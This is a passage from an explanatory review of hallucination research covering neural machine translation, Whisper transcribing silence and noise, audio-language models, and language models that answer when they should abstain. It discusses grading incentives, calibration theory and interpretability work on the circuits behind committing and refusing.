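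Jiang and colleagues measured confidence from the wording of each response. GPT-4o-mini, without access to the image, rated responses from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (an invention with several made-up details). DeepSeek-VL-7B's average rose from 2.80 at the first level to 3.33 at the fourth, so its responses became more assertive as well as more often wrong. For the objects, the models also had to state their confidence as a number. One model reported at the second level that the podium had no microphone and at the third level that it did, both times with a confidence of 95.

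## Translation and speech recognition that ignore their source, from 2018

When a model answers a question about a photograph in one word, the user has written all the text that competes with the photograph. In a longer output, the model writes more and more of that text itself. A translation program's decoder predicts each word from the encoded source sentence and the words it has already written (the prefix). After a few words, the prefix alone often makes the next word easy to guess, so the decoder can finish a fluent sentence without using the source.

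Ordinary training does little to prevent this. During training, the decoder is given the words of a correct translation as its prefix, so the prefix always fits the source and is reliable. In use, the prefix consists of the decoder's own output, which may be wrong, and the decoder has not been trained to disregard it. Researchers call this mismatch between the prefixes in training and in use exposure bias.

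### From pizzas to the United States

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, give an example of a translation that lost its source. The German sentence states that production reached 30 million pizzas in 1995. The English output never mentions pizzas:

| Output | Support in the German | Support in the prefix |
|---|---|---|
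| the | None | None yet, but many sentences start this way |
| us | None | A common noun after "the" |
| for example | None | Often follows the name of a country |
| has been | None | "The us" needs a verb |
| in the past two decades | At most a loose link to 1995 | "Has been" suits a period of time |
| but has been in the same position as the us | None | Repeats "has been in the" and "the us" |
| and has been in the united states | None | Repeats "has been in the" again |

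The last column is an interpretation of the output, not a measurement, but it shows how each word could be a sensible choice given the words before it. Suppose that after "the us, for example" the source adds 2 to the log-odds of "production" over "has", while the prefix adds 5 to the log-odds of "has" over "production". "Has" then leads by 3 and gets 95 per cent of the probability that the two words share, because it fits the grammar and not because of any evidence about pizzas.

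### Adding one word to the source

Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, showed that researchers could trigger such outputs deliberately, and described the results as "completely untethered from the source material". Raunak and colleagues used a version of their test:

1. Translate a sentence, and continue only if the result overlaps reasonably well with a human translation.
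2. Insert one common word at the start of the source.
3. Translate the altered sentence.
4. Count a hallucination if the two translations have almost nothing in common.

They suspected that the failures came from sentences the model had memorised. To measure memorisation, they trained ten German–English models on different subsets of 160,000 sentence pairs and compared how well models translated a sentence with and without it in their training data. They then tried inserting each of 30 words into the 100 most memorised sentences and into 100 others. At least one insertion caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences but in only one of the others. With a cruder measure of memorisation that counted only exact matches, the numbers were 8 and 4.

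A memorised sentence is one the model translates well only because the sentence was in its training data. An extra word may stop the model from recognising the sentence, and the model then has little ability to translate it from its parts.

### Wrong pairs in the training data

Translation companies often collect training pairs from the web automatically, so some sentences come with the wrong translation. Raunak and colleagues added 21,000 wrong pairs to their data, about 12 per cent of the total, in four different arrangements. Here is how the resulting models translated a German sentence about an unpleasant situation to avoid in future:

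| Wrong pairs added | Output |
|---|---|
| None | A correct translation |
| 21 German sentences, each repeated with the same wrong translation | "that is what she said" |
| 21 German sentences, each with 1,000 different wrong translations | "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades", and more |
| 21 English sentences, each with 1,000 unrelated German sentences | "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this" |
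| 21,000 different German sentences with unrelated translations | "the us, in particular, is not alone" |

The test sentence was one of the 21 German sentences, so in the second and third rows the model had been trained to translate it wrongly, but in the fourth row it had not. The football sentence was presumably one of the 21 repeated English ones, which the model had learned to produce for a wide variety of unrelated sources. Raunak and colleagues conclude that specific patterns of bad data cause specific kinds of hallucination. Some are fluent but unrelated to the source, and others are repetitive.

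### Dividing credit between source and prefix

In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) measured how much each word of a translation depends on the source. They adapted layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the logit of the chosen word, assigns it a total relevance of 1, and passes that relevance back through the network to the input words.

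At each step, a unit divides its share among the units that fed it, in proportion to how much each one raised its activity. If unit i contributed zᵢⱼ to unit j, then

share passed from j to i = share of j × positive part of zᵢⱼ / sum of all positive parts

Suppose a unit holds 0.6 of the total and three units contributed 3, 1 and −2 to it. The negative contribution counts as zero, so the first unit receives 0.45, the second 0.15 and the third nothing. Attention layers need an approximation because they don't simply add up their inputs, but the rule that nothing is gained or lost still holds. Some of the total passes from the decoder into the encoder and ends up on the source words. The rest ends up on the prefix:

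source contribution + prefix contribution = 1

If three source words receive 0.40, 0.25 and 0.10, and two prefix words receive 0.15 and 0.10, the source contribution is 0.75.

Voita and colleagues applied this to English–French models, averaging over 1,000 sentence pairs at a time. The source contribution fell as the translation grew longer. When they replaced the prefix with words from an unrelated sentence, the source contribution dropped sharply at every position, even if the false prefix was only one word long. The drop shows that the model relied less on the source, but it doesn't show that the model's next word was wrong.

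Two changes to training increased the source contribution after a false prefix. The first trained the model on its own translations, scored by their closeness to the correct one, which removes exposure bias. The second replaced a tenth of the words in the training prefixes with random ones, which made the prefix less reliable. Replacing words in the source reduced the source contribution. Models trained on more sentence pairs generally relied on the source more.

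This measure only approximates how much the input constrains the output. The first word has no prefix, so its source contribution is always 1, even if the decoder begins every translation with "the" regardless of the source. Source contribution can also come from parts of the source that carry no information. Earlier studies had found that a hallucinating decoder directs nearly all its attention to punctuation and the end-of-sentence marker. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) found that the pattern of contributions across the source words was a better sign of hallucination than the balance between source and prefix.

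### Careless Whisper

Speech recognition can use the same design, with sound as the source. Whisper, which OpenAI released in September 2022, encodes up to 30 seconds of audio at a time, and its decoder generates the transcript. The transcript of a silent recording is blank only if the decoder outputs the end-of-text marker before any text.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper on 13,140 short recordings of interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They transcribed the recordings twice, in April and May 2023, and looked for extra text that differed between the two runs. After checking by hand, they found hallucinations in 187 recordings, or 1.4 per cent. This is probably an undercount, because the method missed any invented text that was identical in both runs.

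The transcripts were usually accurate until the invented text began. One speaker trailed off after saying that Cinderella danced with the prince, and Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" Another described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added several sentences about a man who killed people. Koenecke and colleagues classed 38 per cent of the hallucinated transcripts as harmful. Of the hallucinated transcripts, 19 per cent contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13 per cent made up names, relationships or illnesses, and 8 per cent imitated a video presenter or gave a website. Some fell into more than one group.

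Whisper hallucinated in 1.7 per cent of recordings of speakers with aphasia and 1.2 per cent of recordings of the control group. Speakers with aphasia pause more, and on average 41 per cent of the length of their recordings contained no voice, compared with 15 per cent for the control group. In a statistical model that accounted for both pauses and word count, a difference of that size raised the odds of a hallucination by about 28 per cent, and ten extra words raised them by about 75 per cent. Pauses therefore explain only part of the risk.

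Speech services from Google, Amazon and three other companies produced no comparable hallucinations on the 187 recordings. That comparison favours them, because the researchers had selected recordings on which Whisper hallucinated. Whisper had improved by December 2023, when only 12 of the 187 still caused hallucinations.

### Captions that did not match the sound

Koenecke and colleagues suggested that Whisper relies too heavily on language modelling and that noise during pauses triggers the invented text. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* suggests another cause, the training data. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of internet audio without checking the transcripts by hand, so stretches of silence, noise or music may have come with unrelated text.

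The wording of Whisper's invented text supports this explanation. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 clips of noise, everyday sounds and silence, and it produced words for 40.3 per cent of them. "Thank you" made up a quarter of these outputs and "thanks for watching" another tenth, while some outputs were subtitle writers' credits. Such phrases are common at the end of online videos, often over music. If thousands of different closing tunes came with the same caption, the training data would resemble Raunak and colleagues' fourth arrangement, which produced the football player. This is still an inference from Whisper's output, not a finding from inspecting the data.

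The particular sound seems to have little effect on the text Whisper produces. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 clips, the same sound often led to different text. Whisper transcribed nonexistent words in 52 per cent of the one-second versions, 12 per cent of the ten-second ones and 62 per cent of the thirty-second ones.

Bad captions would also explain why Whisper gives the invented text a high probability. If silence was often captioned "thanks for watching" in the training data, a model that gives that phrase a high probability for silence is predicting the data accurately. Whisper's built-in filter removes a segment only if the model both rates speech as unlikely and gives the transcript a low average probability. Invented transcripts often meet neither condition, so the filter lets them through.

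### Why published rates differ

On audio without speech, any text is an error, so researchers can measure hallucination directly, though they differ in what they count. *AURA* (2026) distinguishes a raw rate, which includes outputs consisting only of punctuation, from a normalised rate, which excludes them. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) and *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) show that this choice can make a large difference. All the figures below are for Whisper large-v3.

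| Study | Audio | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | 301,317 clips of noise, sounds and silence | Letters or numbers | 40.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | 8,732 city sounds | Any text | 99.97% |
| Zolkepli | 42 clips of silence with faint noise | Words | 61.9% |
| Zolkepli | The same 42 clips | Any text, including a full stop | 100% |

In Wang and colleagues' test, 55 per cent of the clips produced just "so". The decoder cannot have drifted away from its source in these one-word transcripts, because it had no earlier words to follow. This suggests that the error comes from what the model has learned to output when given noise. Drift may matter more for the 8.5 per cent of outputs that were longer than five tokens.

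### Retraining three heads

Wang and colleagues also tested a different kind of speech recogniser, Conformer-CTC, on the city sounds, and it produced text for only 13.5 per cent of them. This type of model labels each short slice of sound with a piece of text or a blank, which gives it an explicit output for silence, and no label depends on the text before it. The two models also had different training data, so the design may not explain the whole difference.

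To find the source of Whisper's errors, Wang and colleagues disabled the decoder's self-attention heads, which carry information between the words of the transcript. Each layer has 20 heads, numbered 0 to 19. The researchers disabled the head with the same number in every layer, one number at a time, and then disabled the heads that contributed most to the errors as a group. Disabling heads 1, 6 and 11 reduced the rate of these errors from 99.97 to 24.1 per cent. It also raised the word error rate on clear recordings of English audiobooks from 2.1 to 3.6 per cent. The word error rate counts wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken.

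They then switched the heads back on and retrained only those three on 105 hours of noise and music, with an empty transcript as the target. After five passes through the data, the resulting model, Calm-Whisper, produced text for 15.5 per cent of the clips, and its word error rate on the audiobooks was still only 2.2 per cent. When they retrained the whole decoder in the same way, it produced no text for noise, but its word error rate on speech rose to 100 per cent.

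They retrained 96 heads, three in each of the 32 layers of Whisper's decoder. A head's number has no fixed meaning from one layer to the next, so the phrase "three heads" makes the fault sound more localised than it is. They also chose the heads and tested the result on the same clips, and report no comparison with three other heads. Zolkepli's experiments suggest that the fault lies elsewhere. When he retrained only the attention layers, Whisper still wrote words for 76 to 91 per cent of real recordings without speech. When he also retrained the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, this fell to between 24 and 81 per cent. He used different training data and counted errors differently, so the two results do not directly contradict each other, but they leave the location of the fault uncertain.

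Another approach leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* used a sparse autoencoder to find features in Whisper's encoder that predicted invented text. Adjusting these features while the model ran reduced the rate of invented text for large-v3 from 86.9 to 27.3 per cent, with a small loss of accuracy on speech.

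### What each remedy costs in real speech

The simplest remedy is voice-activity detection, in which a separate program removes the parts of a recording without speech before Whisper receives it. A filter can instead work on the transcript, deleting repeated text and phrases that Whisper is known to invent. Barański and colleagues compared the two on speech with noises added before or after it:

| Processing | Transcripts with repetition or a listed phrase | Word error rate |
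|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 104.8% |
| WebRTC voice detector | 12.5% | 68.3% |
| Silero voice detector | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Output filter | 0% | 17.1% |
| Silero and output filter | 0% | 6.5% |

The filter's perfect score in the middle column means little, because the test measured exactly what the filter deletes. The word error rate is more informative, but it combines invented words with real ones that the detector or filter removed, so it doesn't show how much speech each method lost.

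Detectors also let some noise through. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which Silero classified only 61 per cent of environmental sounds correctly. A detector that removes more noise will also tend to remove more quiet or unclear speech, which could be a particular problem for people with speech disorders.

A filter that deletes commonly invented phrases can also delete phrases that people really said. Barański and colleagues left "thank you" off their list because people say it so often, although it was the most common invented phrase. They included "thanks for watching", so the filter would delete it even when a presenter had said it. Zolkepli compiled a longer list of invented phrases in 100 languages. On recordings without speech, 54 per cent of large-v3's outputs matched a listed phrase exactly, but so did about a fifth of its outputs on recordings with speech.

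Training on silence with empty targets changes the model itself, and it can teach the model to write less whether or not anyone is speaking. Zolkepli tested this by retraining Whisper 66 times, in 33 pairs. Both models in a pair trained on noise, music and silence with empty transcripts, along with some speech. One of them also heard 22,845 recordings in which a synthetic voice spoke phrases that Whisper tends to invent, each with its correct transcript. This taught the model that "thanks for watching" is sometimes the right answer. The table gives the results for one pair and for the quietest model:

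| Model | Words over real audio without speech | Spoken phrases recovered | Word error rate, audiobooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% |
| Without the spoken phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% |
| With the spoken phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% |
| Quietest, without the spoken phrases | 7.1% | 29.2% | 11.3% |

Zolkepli considers the third model the best of the 66. In 31 of the 33 pairs, adding the spoken phrases made the model write fewer words over audio without speech. The pair in the table is one of the two exceptions. Its model trained without the phrases wrote fewer words over such audio but missed nearly half of the phrases people might really say. The improvement in recovering phrases may be partly due to testing on the same kind of synthetic speech used in training.

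Almost all the models did about as well as the original on English audiobooks, but all of them did worse on average across 58 languages. Wang and colleagues tested Calm-Whisper for lost accuracy only on audiobooks, so they could have missed losses of this kind.

### Speech and audio models in 2026

Newer speech recognition systems still produce text from noise. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech, not OpenAI's Whisper, tested several on a set of noise recordings. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2 per cent of the files, and FunASR for 29.3 per cent. The paper's own model, which learns to estimate how uncertain the signal is and uses the estimate to guide its decoder, produced text for 4.5 per cent. That estimate plays a role similar to precision in predictive coding. The researchers assembled the noise set themselves, so the result needs confirmation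 on other recordings.

Audio-language models, which answer questions about sound, can make the same mistake. *HalluAudio* (2026) includes a recording with no intelligible speech, paired with a question about what the speaker says. GPT-4o-Audio-Preview returned a sentence about rising tuition costs, and Gemini-2.5-Flash reported that a woman had asked about a movie. Two smaller models answered "Thank you for watching!" and "and subscribe for more videos!", as Whisper might have. Only Step-Audio-2-Mini identified white noise.

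This is a single recording, newer models have since replaced some of those tested, and the question wrongly implies that somebody is speaking. The marking was also strict, as *HalluAudio* lists Kimi-Audio-7B's reply "I don't know" among the errors even though it contains nothing made up.

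## Language models that answer when they should abstain, from 2023

*HalluAudio* counts "I don't know" as an error, as do most tests of language models, and some researchers think this encourages models to guess. A question typed as text usually reaches the model intact, but the model may never have learned the answer, or the question may depend on a passage that the model wasn't given. In either case, the model should abstain.

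Language models often answer when they should abstain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

### Facts that appear once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gave a statistical reason for such errors that does not depend on the network's design or on mistakes in its training text. The reason applies to arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which a model cannot predict from patterns as it can the spelling of a rare word.

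The argument uses an estimate that Alan Turing devised. In a sample, the share of observations that occur exactly once is roughly the probability that the next observation will be new. Suppose a training text states birthdays a million times, and 200,000 of these statements are the only mention of a person's birthday. Then about 20 per cent of further statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays are not in the training text.

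Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to match the distribution of its training text. A model that does this will state the birthdays of unfamiliar people about as often as the text does, but it has no information about the dates. If it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, it will be wrong about these people 364 times in 365. If they account for a fifth of the birthdays it states, and it gets the rest right, its overall error rate on birthdays will be almost 20 per cent.

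Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve this. If the training text gives a date for half of the unfamiliar people and "I don't know" for the rest, a model that matches it will also give a date half the time, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong.

Here the model gives each date a probability of 1 in 365, which matches its chance of being right, so only the wording of the answer is overconfident.

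Kalai and Vempala's original result did not cover questions or abstentions. The 2025 paper extends it to both. With at least 99 per cent probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of the N training examples that state a fact appearing only once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. For birthdays, m is 364. If s is 20 per cent and δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8 per cent with a million examples and 18 per cent with 100 million. The simpler statement that the error rate is at least s is therefore an approximation for very large training sets.

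### Why generating is harder than checking

The 2025 paper also derives a more general bound by comparing generation with classification. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are errors chosen at random. Let V be the number of possible valid statements and E the number of possible errors. A language model can take this test if a program accepts every statement to which the model gives a probability above 1/E. Then

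error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − V/E − δ

The test has two kinds of mistake, and each implies errors in generation:

- **Accepting an error.** Each accepted error has a probability above 1/E. If the program accepts a tenth of all errors, the model must generate those errors at least a tenth of the time.
- **Rejecting a valid statement.** If a tenth of the training text consists of statements the program rejects, a calibrated model must also produce rejected statements about a tenth of the time. Valid ones can account for at most V/E of its output, so the rest are errors.

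Each half of the test contributes half of the test's error rate, which is why the bound has a factor of two. For one person's birthday with no option to abstain, V is 1 and E is 364. If the model spreads its probability evenly, each date gets 1/365, so the program rejects every date, including the true one, and is wrong on half of the test. The bound then gives the model an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7 per cent, almost exactly the rate that guessing produces.

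This comparison helps predict which errors models will make. They make few spelling mistakes because valid and invalid spellings are easy to separate. They make more errors on tasks they are poorly suited to. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", partly because it receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one.

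The original theory defines a fact narrowly, as a statement that the source of the training text could contain (*Innovation*, 2026). Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

### Whether the errors are inevitable

The theorem does not rule out systems that never make false statements, such as a model that always answers "I don't know" or a program that looks up a fixed list of questions and abstains on all others. Both avoid errors by not matching the training distribution. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, since models can abstain when uncertain. GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, so the bound constrains finished chatbots less. The theorem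 explains why a newly pretrained model invents facts, but not why it still does so after further training.

Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that any language model must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept this but deny that it explains failures in practice. For example, there are infinitely many questions longer than a million characters, but people almost never ask them, so a model could fail on every one and still have a tiny error rate. Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can bring the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily close to zero.

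Their theorem does not contradict Kalai and Vempala's result, which they set aside as concerning a different situation. A fact that appears in the data once or never is a case of insufficient data. The theorem could also require an impossibly large amount of data, because it assumes nothing about how the answer to one question relates to the answer to another, and there are about 10¹⁴¹ different strings of 100 letters.

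### What grading rewards

Kalai and colleagues blame grading for the errors that remain after further training. Under the usual rule, a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. Even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine grade answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, may give "I don't know" some credit, but possibly less than it gives an answer containing invented facts.

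Their alternative is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. For a model whose answer has probability p of being right,

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is zero when p equals t, so answering pays only above the threshold. The table shows the effect on an answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right:

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score | Better choice |
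|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version published in *Nature*, gives the correct figure, 3.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. The proposal is new in telling the model the penalty and applying it in the main tests that developers compete on, since few people pay attention to separate hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered nearly all of them and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. When the questions included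 the scoring rule, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two.

In a test of a simple remedy, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every question twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy.

The arithmetic proves that ordinary grading rewards guessing, but it doesn't show how much of a model's guessing comes from grading. The experiment changed how finished models answered without changing their training. A penalty for wrong answers works only if a model can estimate its chance of being right and act on that estimate. Other researchers have looked inside models for this ability.

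### Known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a name. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to examine the model's activity at the last token of each name, and scored each feature by

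separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

For features that signal an unknown name, the subtraction is reversed. The most general features, which worked for all four kinds of name, were in the middle layers. One responded to "Michael Jordan", and another responded to "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent film "20 Angry Men".

To test for a causal effect, the researchers asked the smaller Gemma 2 chat model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost every time. It refused much less often when they altered the weights so that no part of the network could produce this feature. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one case led the model to invent facts about a basketball player who does not exist. The researchers also compared the results with those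 of ten random features, a control missing from *From Noise to Narrative*.

The experiments show that these features can control refusals. But the added vectors were about twice as long as the model's own activity vector, so an unfamiliar name may never have such a strong effect by itself. The effects were also weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not had the chat training that teaches refusals, so Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training repurposed an existing recognition mechanism. The unknown-name feature also reduces later heads' attention to the name, which interferes with retrieving facts.

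### Refusal as the default

Anthropic researchers reported a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. According to the summary in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026), the model refuses by default, and features for recognised names suppress the refusal. This is useful when the model has learned the relevant fact. If the name is familiar but the model has not learned the fact, these features can still suppress the refusal, and the model produces a plausible answer.

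In Claude, as in Jackson's theory, false content appears when a restraint stops working, but the cause in Claude is a misleading signal that turns the restraint off, not damage.

Kazei attributes the same default to Gemma 2, but Ferrando and colleagues' results fit that account less well. If only recognition prevented Gemma from refusing, strengthening the known-name feature should have removed most refusals, but it had only a slight effect. Removing the unknown-name feature had a large effect, so signs of unfamiliarity may trigger refusal in Gemma.

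### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

Recognising names doesn't help with questions that are unanswerable for other reasons. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from each of three sets. The unanswerable ones included open questions with no definitive answer, questions about a passage that lacks the answer, and questions that need several documents, one of which is missing.

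They measured each model's inclination to answer before it produced its first token. Tokens that begin phrases such as "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence" formed the abstaining set, and all other tokens counted as committing to an answer. Then

margin = highest logit of any committing token − highest logit of any abstaining token

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so its best committing token was about 26 times as probable as its best abstaining token. The sign of the margin correctly predicted whether the models would answer or abstain in 97.6 per cent of cases.

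When an answerable question was compared with an unanswerable one, the unanswerable question had the lower margin about 81 per cent of the time. Yet on average the models had a positive margin for 27 per cent of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 per cent for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41 per cent for Gemma 3 4B. Nguyen and colleagues call this a failure of control, because the models contain information about which questions are unanswerable but do not use it. However, the 81 per cent is an average over many questions, so it does not prove that a usable signal was present each time a model wrongly answered.

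### Finding the circuit

Every attention head and feed-forward layer adds a vector to the residual stream, so the margin is approximately a sum of their contributions. If three parts contribute 5, 1 and −4, the margin is 2 and the model answers. To find the parts that matter, Nguyen and colleagues attached a gate to each one, a number between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on) that multiplies its output. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained only the gates:

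1. They trained the gates to raise the margin for answerable questions and lower it for unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from those gates, they continued the training while pushing every gate towards 1. A gate that stayed closed marked its part as abstention-promoting.
3. They returned to the gates from step 1 and continued while pushing every gate towards 0. A gate that stayed open marked its part as commitment-promoting.

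Most gates followed the push. The parts that resisted it form the circuit, which made up 2.0 to 11.8 per cent of each model's parts (median 5.2 per cent).

The method does not guarantee that the two labels are accurate. Training tends to close a gate when the part it controls contributes more to the margin on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. Such a part does not necessarily lower the margin at all, so the labels need support from further tests.

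In the first four-fifths of the layers, the contributions add up in favour of answering, even for unanswerable questions on which the model eventually abstains. When it abstains, the margin in favour of answering then drops sharply. When it wrongly answers, the margin keeps rising until about nine-tenths of the way through the layers, then falls too little for the model to abstain. Parts that promote answering also tend to come earlier than parts that promote abstaining. They are more than twice as numerous about two-thirds of the way through the network, but the numbers are nearly equal by the end.

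This sequence suggests that the correction comes too late, but the experiments did not test whether an earlier correction would have worked. They changed the strength of the parts, not their order.

### Strengthening and removing parts

Nguyen and colleagues amplified each type of part by a factor of up to three. The table gives the average rates of two errors: abstaining on answerable questions and answering unanswerable ones.

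| Parts amplified | Needless abstentions | Unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Commitment-promoting | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Abstention-promoting | 41.5% | 19.7% |

This is causal evidence that the parts influence the decision in the direction their labels suggest. But each change reduced one error by about as much as it increased the other, so their average stayed near 31 per cent. Amplifying the abstention-promoting parts made the models more reluctant to answer in general, but no better at recognising unanswerable questions. Adding a fixed number to the score for "yes" had a comparable effect in Bendre and colleagues' experiments on images.

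Amplifying the commitment-promoting parts much more strongly, by a factor of 10, almost eliminated needless abstentions, but amplifying the abstention-promoting parts by a factor of 1,000 still left many unsupported answers. A network rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it, so a very large contribution from one part outweighs the rest. The test therefore measures what each part can do almost alone, under conditions that never occur in normal use.

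The effects of removing parts are harder to reconcile with two opposing groups. Without the abstention-promoting parts, the models switched from abstaining to answering more often than the reverse, as expected. Without the commitment-promoting parts, they also switched mostly to answering (31.7 per cent, against 3.4 per cent in the other direction). Nguyen and colleagues explain that the commitment-promoting parts carry the information that separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Removing them damaged that separation much more than removing the same number of random parts did, so they must do more than promote answering.

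### Reading the circuit

Adding up the contributions discards information. Contributions of 6 and −5 give the same margin as 1 and 0, but the first pair may be a warning sign that the second is not. Nguyen and colleagues therefore trained a small network to decide whether to abstain from the separate contributions of the circuit's parts. HaMI, an earlier method, makes a similar decision from the model's full activity. The table gives the average share of correct decisions across the ten models:

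| Basis for the decision | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Sign of the margin | 69.2% |
| Same number of random parts outside the circuit | 69.4% |
| HaMI | 79.2% |
| The circuit | 81.4% |

The comparison with random parts shows that the 12.2-point gain over the margin depends on which parts the network reads. The gain over HaMI is much smaller. On two other sets of questions that were not used in training, the network beat the margin by an average of 6.9 points.

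Needless abstentions fell from 32.0 to 12.7 per cent. If the test had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, which is consistent with the published averages, unsupported answers fell only from 29.6 to about 24.5 per cent. About four-fifths of the gain would then come from answering questions that the models had needlessly refused, and most of the unsupported answers would remain.

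### The first words of a refusal

Kazei used 784 questions to study the same choice in three smaller models. The questions covered well-known facts, obscure facts that the training data probably included, and events after the training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 questions correctly, refused 147 and answered 402 incorrectly.

All 147 refusals were to questions about later events. The model never refused a question about an obscure older fact, although it got two-thirds of those questions wrong. For example, it confidently named the wrong winner of the 1968 Academy Award for best actor. A recent date in the question seems to trigger refusal in this model, whether or not it has learned the answer. Its token probabilities were only slightly higher in correct answers, averaging about 90 per cent, than in incorrect ones, where they averaged 86 per cent.

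Kazei identified a direction in the model's activity that separated upcoming refusals from wrong answers, then pushed the activity along it just before the first token. The table gives the results for 30 questions Qwen had answered wrongly and 30 it had answered correctly, with the size of the push measured relative to the length of the activity vector.

| Push towards refusal | Wrong answers that became refusals | Correct answers that stayed correct |
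|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 13% | 87% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 57% |
| 1.8 | 30% | 53% |

After a push of 0.9, 97 per cent of the wrong answers began with words typical of a refusal, such as "As of", but most still went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to start with such words, without changing its activity, also produced refusals in about a third of cases. The direction therefore controls how the response begins more than how it ends. The first token predicted the whole response well when Nguyen and colleagues let models choose it, but it is a much poorer guide when it is imposed.

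Pushing the other way, to suppress refusals, turned 77 per cent of them into wrong answers and left 93 per cent of correct answers unchanged. Those refusals had been preventing invented answers, not concealing knowledge.

Kazei found no feature in Qwen that marked a wrong answer as invented. He concludes that this model answers by default, the reverse of the finding in Claude, and that later training probably determines a model's default. A search with one sparse autoencoder cannot rule out such a feature, especially as this one captured only about half of the variation in the model's activity.

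### Incentives and circuits together

Kazei's data also show how grading could favour one default over another. Meta's training for Llama 3 included refusals for questions that the model had answered confidently but wrongly. Llama 3.2 3B refused 475 of the 487 questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly. The counts below follow from Kazei's figures for all 488 such questions:

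| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95 | 1 |
| Refused | 147 | 475 |
| Wrong | 246 | 12 |
| Score if wrong answers cost nothing | 95 | 1 |
| Score if each wrong answer costs 1 | −151 | −11 |

On these questions, the model that guesses scores much higher on ordinary accuracy, but a penalty of one point reverses the order. The models also differ in other ways, including what they had learned, so the table does not show that Llama's training caused the whole difference.

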